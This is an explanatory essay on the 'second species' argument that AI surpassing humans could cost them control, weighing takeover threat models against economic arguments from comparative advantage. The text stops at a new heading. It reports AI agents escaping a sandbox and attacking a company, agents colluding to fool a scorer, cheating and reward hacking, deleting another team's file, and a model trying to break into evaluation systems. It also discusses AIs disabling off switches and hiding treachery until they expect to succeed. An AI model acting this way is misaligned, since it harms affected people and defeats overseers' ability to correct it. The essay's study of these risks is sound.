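# The second species argument: would humans lose control because AI surpasses them at most tasks?

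## The second species argument and its premises

The second species argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans would displace them as the dominant "species" on Earth, as humans displaced the other apes. If this happened, humans would lose control, meaning their collective ability to decide the long-run course of events and to reverse decisions they dislike.

The best-known form of the comparison comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. The future of gorillas now depends almost entirely on what humans allow. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence, and he calls this the "gorilla problem". Few people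 bear gorillas any ill will, but people want their land and the gorillas cannot stop them from taking it.

The worry that machines will take control from humans predates the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), Samuel Butler inferred from the pace of mechanical improvement that people were building their own successors, and would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. In a 1951 lecture that Russell quotes, Alan Turing reasoned that thinking machines would not die, could improve one another's thinking and would soon surpass human abilities, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be the last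 invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) classes these early ideas as influential but pure speculation.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has since brought the worry to a wide public. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their human-built confines and done real-world damage, he warned that AI will become harder to control as it gets smarter (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). Hinton likes to ask for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he rejected the Covid virus as an example because it disrupts human life without being in charge of it, and accepted only one, a baby controlling its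 mother. The mother cannot stand the crying and cares about the baby's welfare, and the gap in intelligence is comparatively small. Hinton concludes that developers should give AI something like maternal concern for people instead of trying to dominate it (Fortune, 2025).

The exception of the baby and its mother matters because the baby's power over her depends on what she wants. A much cleverer mother with the same feelings would presumably still get up at night to care for it.

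### AI Impacts' summary

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the argument premise by premise in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. They observe that when humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, humans tend to get their way, and they attribute this to humans' superior cognitive abilities. From this they infer that if another "species" appeared with abilities superior to humans', humans would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value. The remaining premise is that AI will be that species.

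The argument depends most on its middle inference, which uses one case to support a general rule that the cognitively superior species ends up in charge. People can dispute the explanation of even that case, since human dominance may owe more to culture than to individual brains (an objection that Grace and colleagues list themselves). Getting from lost control to a worthless future takes a further assumption about what AI would do with its power, which Grace and colleagues do not state. Butler, for example, thought that machines would probably treat people kindly, if only because they would need people to build and repair them.

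AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls this the most succinct argument for AI risk but also "very far from airtight logic". He values it as an intuition pump when there is time for only two sentences.

### Ngo's four premises

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, coined the label "second species" argument and tried to make it more exact. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Ngo's opening statement already contains a condition that AI Impacts' summary lacks: humanity might become the second most powerful species if AIs "don't want to obey us". Ngo then defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of the following:

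1. Humans will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals. Many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and the goals will sometimes generalise to a larger scope.
3. The goals will be misaligned, that is, in conflict with what people want. Human desires are complex, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
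4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo is most confident of the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second. Ngo judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the high confidence in the fourth applies only to AIs that are already superintelligent, goal-directed and misaligned, and means that those AIs would win control. Ngo attaches no numbers to the ranking, but conditional probabilities multiply, so someone who gave the four premises, in order, 90%, 60%, 70% and 80% would give the whole argument about 30%.

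Ngo concedes that the reasoning about what AGIs will want may rely too heavily on analogy with people, but sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without it. Ngo also attributes human success to both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive." If that is right, an AI with the intelligence but not the drive would have only part of what let humans surpass the other apes.

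### From superior intelligence to control

Ngo does not think the first three premises are enough to show that AIs would take control. Modern scientific knowledge makes people far more capable than their Stone Age ancestors, but a single modern human sent back to the Stone Age with only that knowledge would probably not take over the world. The traveller could be in only one place at a time, could not move or send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have almost no infrastructure.

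Ngo sees general reasons both for and against expecting humans to lose control. Greater intelligence brings power through large-scale coordination and new technology, which helped humans dominate the planet and drove later shifts of power such as the industrial revolution. If misaligned AGIs were collectively much better at both than all humans and aligned AGIs combined, we should expect them to amass more resources, unless something constrained them or they coordinated badly. But taking over the world is very hard. People in power usually act when they see their position eroding, and they may find solutions to a concrete threat that nobody thinks of while it is abstract.

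The disasters Ngo finds most plausible fall into two groups. In one, which Ngo takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, companies and institutions hand more and more of their decisions to AGIs, or AGIs acquire that influence for themselves, until society could no longer recover if the automated systems all failed together. Humans lose influence because they are less competitive at strategically important tasks, without any single AGI seizing the world. Ngo observes that large corporations already amass power despite public disapproval, but the people who staff them pull them somewhat towards human values, and a group of AGIs would lack that influence.

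The other group of scenarios comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk. In these scenarios, a single AGI makes technological breakthroughs largely apart from the wider economy, perhaps in biotechnology, nanotechnology or hacking, and gains enough power to seize control, either against human resistance or by deceiving humans. This requires progress fast enough for one system to get far ahead of everyone else.

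According to Ngo, whether humans would stay in control of AGIs that are not fully aligned depends on four factors: the speed of AI development, the transparency of AI systems, constraints on their deployment, and political and economic coordination among humans.

The speed of AI progress matters because people need time to react, and in the long run it depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If each gain in an AGI's intelligence let it design a successor with a further gain only half as large, the gains would shrink (1, ½, ¼ and so on) and their total would level off at twice the first gain. If each gain allowed a larger one, progress would accelerate. Ngo expects much faster progress eventually but is unsure when it would begin, and gives reasons to doubt a sudden jump. Many competing developers would already have made the easy improvements, the supply of computing power grows fairly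 continuously, and past technologies have mostly advanced steadily, as chess programs did over several decades.

Transparency would let people spot an AI planning treachery and shut it down in time. Researchers can directly read and alter every connection in an artificial neural network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. They can also watch weaker systems for early signs of deceit, but an AI might realise that treachery is possible and, at the same moment, that it would not yet work. Such a system would give no warning until it expected to succeed.

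Developers could constrain AGIs by running them on secure hardware and permitting only approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thought this would be significantly safer but unlikely to survive competition, and expected almost everyone to have an AGI assistant on their phone instead. Ngo also saw little reason to rely on coordination, given the record on global warming, a well-documented and slowly worsening problem. Agreement would be much easier if AI passed human level over decades instead of weeks, and if weaker systems visibly misbehaved first. A reader commenting under Ngo's report was more pessimistic and questioned whether there would be a united "us" at all, since people would enlist AGIs against one another and loosen the constraints to win.

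None of the four factors is how intelligent the AI is. Two equally intelligent AIs could leave humans in very different positions, depending on how quickly they arrived and what their owners connected them to.

An AGI differs from the lone traveller in the Stone Age mainly in how easily it can be copied. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has trained one AGI can run many. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough hardware to make thousands of copies of itself. Ngo argues that intuitions about a single agent would then be outdated and "species" would be the better word, because the copies would form a population that can work in many places and survive the loss of any one member.

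Ngo returned to the point in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, with a thought experiment about 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists whose thinking and computers are sped up a thousandfold. They would do 500 years of work in six months, although they would find it harder to deal with the physical world. Having many copies of an AI would not provide safety either, because, Ngo said, the copies would share the original's alignment or misalignment.

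### Two versions of the argument

People who make the second species argument can therefore mean two different things. In the *capability-only version*, AI's superior ability is enough by itself for humans to lose control. AI Impacts' summary is of this kind, since none of its premises concern AI's goals. AI Impacts lists an argument from human inferiority separately. In the *full version*, which is Ngo's, AI must also have long-term goals that conflict with human ones, and the means to act on them. AI Impacts quotes a similar 2017 remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI, that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it.

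Russell also makes the full version of the argument, although he uses the gorilla comparison. He writes that if we knew only that machines might take over, the only plausible response would be to try to ban human-level AI. He instead traces the danger to the combination of a badly specified objective and the intelligence to pursue it. For example, a sufficiently intelligent machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off.

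The comparison with apes cannot settle which version is right. Humans were more intelligent than gorillas, wanted the same land, and had the numbers and tools to take it. Because all of these were true at once, the case is good evidence that the combination is dangerous, but not that intelligence alone would have been enough. Hinton's example of a mother and baby is a small one, but in it the more intelligent party has the means and no conflicting goal, and the weaker party gets its way. If the capability-only version is true, humans would lose control even to a well-meaning superintelligence, and their only protection would be not to build one. If only the full version is true, they can also work on AI's goals and its means of acting.

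### How far AI has come

The premise that humans will build AI much more intelligent than themselves looks stronger in late 2026 than it did when Ngo ranked it first. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR has found that this horizon is growing exponentially, and it was about an hour in March 2025. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the trend is strong evidence about software work, weaker evidence about other abilities such as political persuasion, and no evidence about the models' goals.

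In the interview with Filan, Ngo judged that developers would keep using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ngo also expected goal-directed behaviour to come from training environments that reinforce it, so further gains in ability could come with the long-term goals that the full version of the argument depends on.

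## Whether superior intelligence would let AI seize power

To seize power, AI would need both the ability to overcome human resistance and goals that gave it a reason to try. Sceptics of the second species argument dispute that it would have either. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) is one of the fullest lists of their objections, although she also helped write AI Impacts' summary of the argument.

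### Culture and individual intelligence

The comparison with apes suggests that humans dominate because individual humans are cleverer than apes. Grace thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an American of average intelligence today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of that intelligence was his own. Bob can also use banks and instant messaging to work with others, whereas Alice might at best attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

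If this is right, an AI only as intelligent as one person would achieve almost nothing alone, like Ngo's lone traveller to the Stone Age, and a somewhat more intelligent one would still be no match for a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. Grace therefore expects that a somewhat superhuman AI's work would usually be sold, as most people's is, rather than added to a private stock of knowledge. The pay would probably go to the AI's owners. People could also refuse to give AI the legal rights, jobs and positions through which a person draws on society's power.

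An experiment with apes and children supports part of this account. *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and were 3 to 21 years old, and the tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantity and causes, such as working out what had made a sound. The social tasks tested skills such as copying someone else's solution to a problem or communicating without words. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third.

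The children were two years old, and their reasoning about the physical world still had years to develop, so their tie with chimpanzees tells us little about human adults. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children with the social tasks. The tests may also be too coarse to detect some differences in intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests, which surprised the researchers.

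Even at face value, the experiment does not show that intelligence is unimportant, because learning from others is itself a mental skill, and the one at which the children were ahead. AI's advantage would then depend on how well it can absorb human knowledge and coordinate. Grace guesses that AI would easily beat humans at both, and so might be in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. She adds that some knowledge may be hard to get from the internet, because people pass it on through habits and customs or build it into factories. Her point about culture is a good reason not to fear one slightly superhuman machine, but a much weaker reason not to fear a large population of machines that have all learned from the same human writing.

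### Advantages other than intelligence

Grace observes that the more intelligent side often fails to take charge. Elephants do not rule gnats, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. People with an IQ of 130, about the top 2%, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI might have little of any of them.

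The earnings figure is weak evidence about AI, because it compares people who differ modestly and cannot copy themselves. Grace anticipates part of this objection, arguing that people differ from one another more than we might think. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while amateur and random play are perhaps 400 to 2,800 apart. The same may not hold for the skills that win power. As for the gnats, an elephant has no use for their obedience and no tools for enforcing it. Humans do have tools, and have fought mosquitoes by draining marshes and spraying pesticides, with mixed success.

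Human ability also rises as AI improves, since people can use AI too. Grace points out that an AI agent making art in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using 2022 software. An agent would still have some advantages, because it could keep the final goal in mind at every step and would not have to stop to consult a separate tool. But that delay matters little for large decisions, just as someone choosing a mortgage loses little by stopping to use a calculator. How well humans and AI perform together is partly an empirical question.

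Some tasks leave little room for superhuman performance. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. But a struggle for power is a contest, and Grace accepts that contests are different because a player only has to be better than the opponent.

Grace also objects that the argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from people's, can do far more than any individual and seek power, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Ngo's point that human staff restrain corporations is a reasonable answer, but the argument about AI then needs the premise that humans would not restrain AI in the same way. A corporation employs a small share of humanity, coordinates its staff imperfectly and cannot copy its best employees. AI might have none of these limits. If so, the danger would come from its numbers,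 coordination and independence of people as well as from its ability, which counts against the version of the argument that relies on capability alone.

### Many copies and rising capability

Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argued that AI would not need to be more intelligent than people to seize power. Training the first human-level AI would take so much computing power that its developers could then use the same machines to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. For example, if training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the computing power used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

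This is the best answer to the point about the Manhattan Project, because a population of that size could do what a society does. Grace accepts that the total amount of ability matters. She thinks AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems with the ability of a million human civilisations probably could. However, Karnofsky's figure depends on how much computing power it takes to train an AI relative to running it, and an AI that thinks at length about each problem needs more computing power to run. The copies would also have to agree with one another and keep control of data centres that belong to someone else.

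Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put more weight on the quality of an AI's thinking. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against a top chess program, in which we cannot predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. They expect a superintelligence to exploit technologies and weaknesses that people have not discovered, so being unable to describe the attack in advance does not make us safe. But chess gives both players the same pieces, and a much stronger player can still lose after starting with too few. An AI would begin without an army, land or legal standing, and nobody knows how much intelligence it would need to make up for that.

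Many of Grace's objections concern AI that is only somewhat more capable than the best humans. Her critics reply that developers will not stop there, because people will want AI to do things that all of humanity cannot yet do, such as preventing every disease. Competition will also lead developers to build more capable AI. For example, if one political party uses a powerful AI to place its election adverts, the other party will need an AI that can win against it. The critics conclude that developers will eventually build systems able to overpower humanity, even if the first superhuman ones cannot.

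One reply to the critics is that human defences will also improve. A trained soldier with a sword was once only slightly more dangerous than a civilian. Weapons have since become far more powerful, and Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire with just 168 soldiers. By the critics' reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to take over the world, yet no soldier today could take even a small city alone. The closest equivalent is a military coup, but its plotters must win over much of the army, and many coups fail because people who are breaking their promises to the state struggle to trust one another. AIs might face the same difficulty, and people could use some AIs to keep others in check. The critics admitted that they had not dealt with this point well, but answered that AI might improve too quickly for defences to keep up, or that humans might lose control without any AI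 openly breaking the rules.

The comparison with soldiers is reassuring only if AIs find it hard to conspire, and recent evidence on that is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The agents coordinated on a large scale, but they did so to get a better score, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack the same month.

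Bad behaviour can also spread between AIs without any plot. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the teammate's cheat had succeeded. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. This imitation makes it riskier to rely on AIs to police one another, though it is far from a conspiracy against humans.

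### Whether AI would want power

Many sceptics accept that a superintelligence might be able to take over but doubt that it would want to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said evolution gave humans both, but AI does not evolve by fighting for survival and need not have the drive. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not determine which ends to pursue.

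The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a different objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She doubts that intelligence can exist as pure reasoning, separate from emotions, culture and common sense. If she is right, we should not expect an AI to be brilliant at everything else yet fail to notice that its goal is absurd. But an AI could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

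The usual reply to LeCun and Pinker is that an AI needs no instinct for domination to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Russell's coffee-fetching machine disables its off switch without any such instinct. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would also help with most goals. Philosophers call this tendency "instrumental convergence".

Whether AI would want power depends partly on how easily it could get it. Grace agrees that power is useful but points out that it is hard to get. Ruling the universe would probably help her find romance, but trying to conquer it would be a ridiculous way to date. AI might find conquest much easier than she would, but conquest would have to be easier than every ordinary way of reaching the AI's goal. She also argues that gathering power first is worthwhile only for long-term goals. A player who cares only about winning a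 timed game of chess should not spend the time raising money for better training. Her critics answer that goals a few years ahead would be enough if an AI could take over within one year.

Developers might also avoid building AI that pursues goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a future in which AI comes as many services, each with a limited task. One service might design a drug, another test it and a third check the results. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing better AI, without any one system having a plan for the world. Superhuman ability therefore need not come as a second "species", but developers may not choose this path. Companies save time and wages when one agent handles a whole project, and by 2026 they were giving agents a good deal of independent work.

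Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, criticised the classic arguments in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought they often relied on a sudden jump in ability, in which one system becomes vastly more capable before anyone has seen milder versions of its faults. He also objected to reasoning from the set of all possible goals. Perhaps most goals an AI could have would lead it to seek power, but developers do not pick goals at random. Similarly, most aircraft fly even though most ways of assembling their parts would produce something that cannot. Developers shape an AI's goals and abilities together, and can correct bad behaviour as it appears, provided they can see it.

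### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith tried to put numbers on the full version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI that is better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands its own strategic position. For the period up to 2070, he gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

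1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use: 40%.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power: 40%.
6. This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

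Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022, so these figures are out of date, the first most of all. Setting the first to 100% and keeping the others raises the total to about 8%. The fifth step is the most relevant to whether AI could seize power, and Carlsmith thought it less likely than not even after AI had done enormous damage. He assumed that people would notice the damage and fight back. Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also make a disaster look too unlikely, because it might happen without one of the steps.

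### Cheating and capability

If AI became less obedient as it became more capable, the capability-only and full versions of the argument would be hard to tell apart in practice. Tests of cheating offer some evidence on whether this happens. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

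Faisal reported that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models often cheated less than older ones from the same developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5%. So these results don't support the idea that misbehaviour must rise with capability.

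A few months earlier, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found no clear trend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates as 7.8% to 14.1%. AISI concluded that how often a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including alignment training.

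These figures have serious limits. Gray Swan's margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and the company sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself. Rates also vary greatly between tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one software test. A more capable model may hide its cheating better, so a low rate could reflect skill as well as honesty. AISI's monitor missed some cases, and the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

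Cheating on a task is also very different from wanting to rule the world, and a lower rate of cheating does not necessarily mean less danger. At 0.8%, a million runs would still include about 8,000 cheats. AISI warns that the harm could grow even at a constant rate, because more capable models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. In one AISI test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

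## What comparative advantage and human–AI teamwork can protect

A party strong enough to win a conflict may still prefer to trade. Gorillas have little to offer humans in trade, but people might stay useful to AI, or to its owners, even if AI became better at every task. Economists argue that both sides can gain from such trade, however unequal their abilities.

### Why the better producer leaves some work to others

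A producer has an *absolute advantage* in something if it can make more of it than another producer can from the same resources. The *opportunity cost* of using a resource for one job is the best alternative use given up. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even one that is better at making everything.

The best-known application of comparative advantage to AI is Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026). Smith, an economics blogger, imagines a unit of compute (the computing resources used to train and run AI) that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine.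 If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. The human doctor gets the work because nothing else she could do with the hour is worth as much.

The example depends on compute being scarce. If someone could add a second unit of compute for $100, it could see the patient too, and the human doctor would lose the appointment. Smith stressed this condition when he reposted the 2024 essay in 2026. He said he had only argued that people *might* keep plentiful, well-paid jobs, and that one reason they might is a limit on the total amount of AI that does not also apply to people. A shortage of compute would be such a limit, as would restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. A general energy shortage would not be, because people need energy too.

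Smith thinks the physical limit may be enough. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. But he also favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. If human jobs depend on those laws, they depend on people having enough control to pass and enforce them, so the jobs could not be what protects that control.

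Many technologists reply to Smith that compute will become extremely cheap. He answers that abundant compute makes society richer and a richer society demands more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for its least valuable tasks keeps rising. Whether he is right depends on how much an extra unit of compute is worth once compute is abundant.

### What human work would be worth

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, built a mathematical model of this question. He assumes that AGI exists, so compute can do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Let α (alpha) be the units of compute it takes to replicate an hour of a particular kind of human work. Then:

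work done = hours of human labour + (units of compute ÷ α)

Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while arts and crafts are probably supplementary. AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, with or without people alongside it, because the number of people is roughly fixed and any bottleneck left entirely to them would hold back the rest of the economy. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which does not require both sides to specialise completely. For example, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their prices.

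Once AI does all the bottleneck work, each extra unit of compute adds a fixed amount, A, to the economy's output. No employer would then pay more than A × α for an hour of human work, where α is the compute needed to replicate that hour, because compute could do the same work for less. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes 10 units of compute and each unit produces $3 of output, that person's wage can't exceed 10 × $3 = $30 an hour. The wage stays above zero because hiring the person frees 10 units of compute to produce $30 elsewhere. People who do the same bottleneck work as AI earn the full $30. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves to them earn less, since otherwise AI would have taken that work too.

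Wages can hold steady while labour's share of income almost disappears. If all human work in a small economy is equivalent to 10 units of compute and machines supply another 90, people produce 10% of the output and receive 10% of the income. If machines later supply 9,990 units, the human share falls to 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%, at the same wage. Total output has grown a hundredfold, and the owners of compute have received all of the increase.

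Restrepo's figures suggest how far this could go. Estimates of a human brain's computing power run up to about 10^18 operations a second, so ten billion brains would perform 10^28. The world's computers might eventually reach 10^54. The human share would then be about one part in 10^26, and smaller still if AI could replicate human work with less compute than a brain uses.

Better software can also lower the ceiling. If one kind of work takes a tenth as much compute to replicate and nothing else changes, α falls from 10 to 1. Because this is only one kind of work among many, the value of compute hardly changes, so the ceiling drops from $30 to about $3. People with other skills can move to work that is harder to replicate, but those who can do only that job have to accept lower pay. Restrepo expects sudden losses of this kind if software limits automation, and a smoother transition if the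 supply of compute does.

The model only partly supports Smith's claim that AI's opportunity cost keeps rising. In the basic version, the value of a unit of compute levels off however rich society becomes, so wages stop growing. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Better technology then keeps raising the output from each unit of compute, and his equations imply that the wage ceiling would rise too, although labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

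Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they did before, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they produce in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But this is impossible if competitive markets already use everyone as productively as possible. So their work in the AGI economy must be worth at least their old wages.

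This proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also need land and energy, and would compete with AI for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labour. This last step matters a great deal for the second species argument because it assumes that people would keep owning those resources.

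### Horses, subsistence and land

Horses are the usual counterexample. They presumably had a comparative advantage in something after the motor vehicle arrived, but their numbers still collapsed. Smith explains that food for horses was getting cheaper, but urban land for stables and human time to look after them had become scarce as people found more profitable uses for both. The equivalent danger for humans is that AI's owners bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford fuel or food. Smith mentions milder precedents, such as farm businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short. He expects governments to step in before people starve.

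Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. If food and shelter cost a person $8 for every hour worked, someone who can earn at most $3 an hour would still have a comparative advantage in something but could not survive on the pay. They would need savings, part ownership of AI, or help from the state.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. First, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at everything horses did, but AI's lead over people is likely to be uneven. If an AI can replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, each human economist frees AI to do a lot of engineering. Tabarrok notes that even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each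 other. Second, people can use new technology, whereas horses could not drive tractors. Third, people own the AI and will spend much of the wealth it creates on things that other people make.

AI's uneven lead is a real difference, but it protects people less than Tabarrok suggests. In Restrepo's model, AI's lead can vary between kinds of work, and labour's share of income still goes to zero. Tabarrok concedes that people could produce more and still earn less, if automation made their products so abundant that prices fell faster than output rose. He also worries that fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence could replace many workers without making society much richer.

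His point about ownership is stronger, since horses never owned the engines or had any say in how people used them. If people keep their property and their governments, they can tax AI's owners or share the profits, and low wages need not make anyone poor. But then ownership and political power are protecting them, and the second species argument is about whether people would keep them both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He accepts the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage and illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia is faster at making both. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs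 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45, so both countries gain.

Freedonia, however, never considers taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's theory does not imply that Europeans would gain more by trading peacefully with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could have been more profitable than the labour of the people living on it. Similarly, a superintelligence might get more from using Earth's sunlight directly than from leaving it to people and buying what they make with it.

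Some optimists reply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth. Yudkowsky imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy the AI collects by less than a billionth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion is $77. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77, but that does not mean he will. The stranger could not get the money by selling him a biscuit either, if Arnault could buy one for less elsewhere.

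The calculation shows that an AI would not necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. It also shows that even a very weak preference for their survival could outweigh so small a loss. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to, and that the example depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. His argument therefore supports the full version of the second species argument, in which AI's goals conflict with human ones, but not the version that relies on capability alone.

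Ricardo's theorem about gains from trade assumes that each side owns what it brings to the market and is free to refuse a deal, so we can't use it to predict who would keep control if one side could take what it wanted. Legal rights could make trading a better option than taking, but someone has to enforce them. Even if property were secure, people could earn good wages without having control. In the example with 9,990 units of machine compute, people earn as much as ever, but the economy would lose only 0.1% of its output if they all stopped working, so a strike would give them little bargaining power.

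### Whether people and AI do better together

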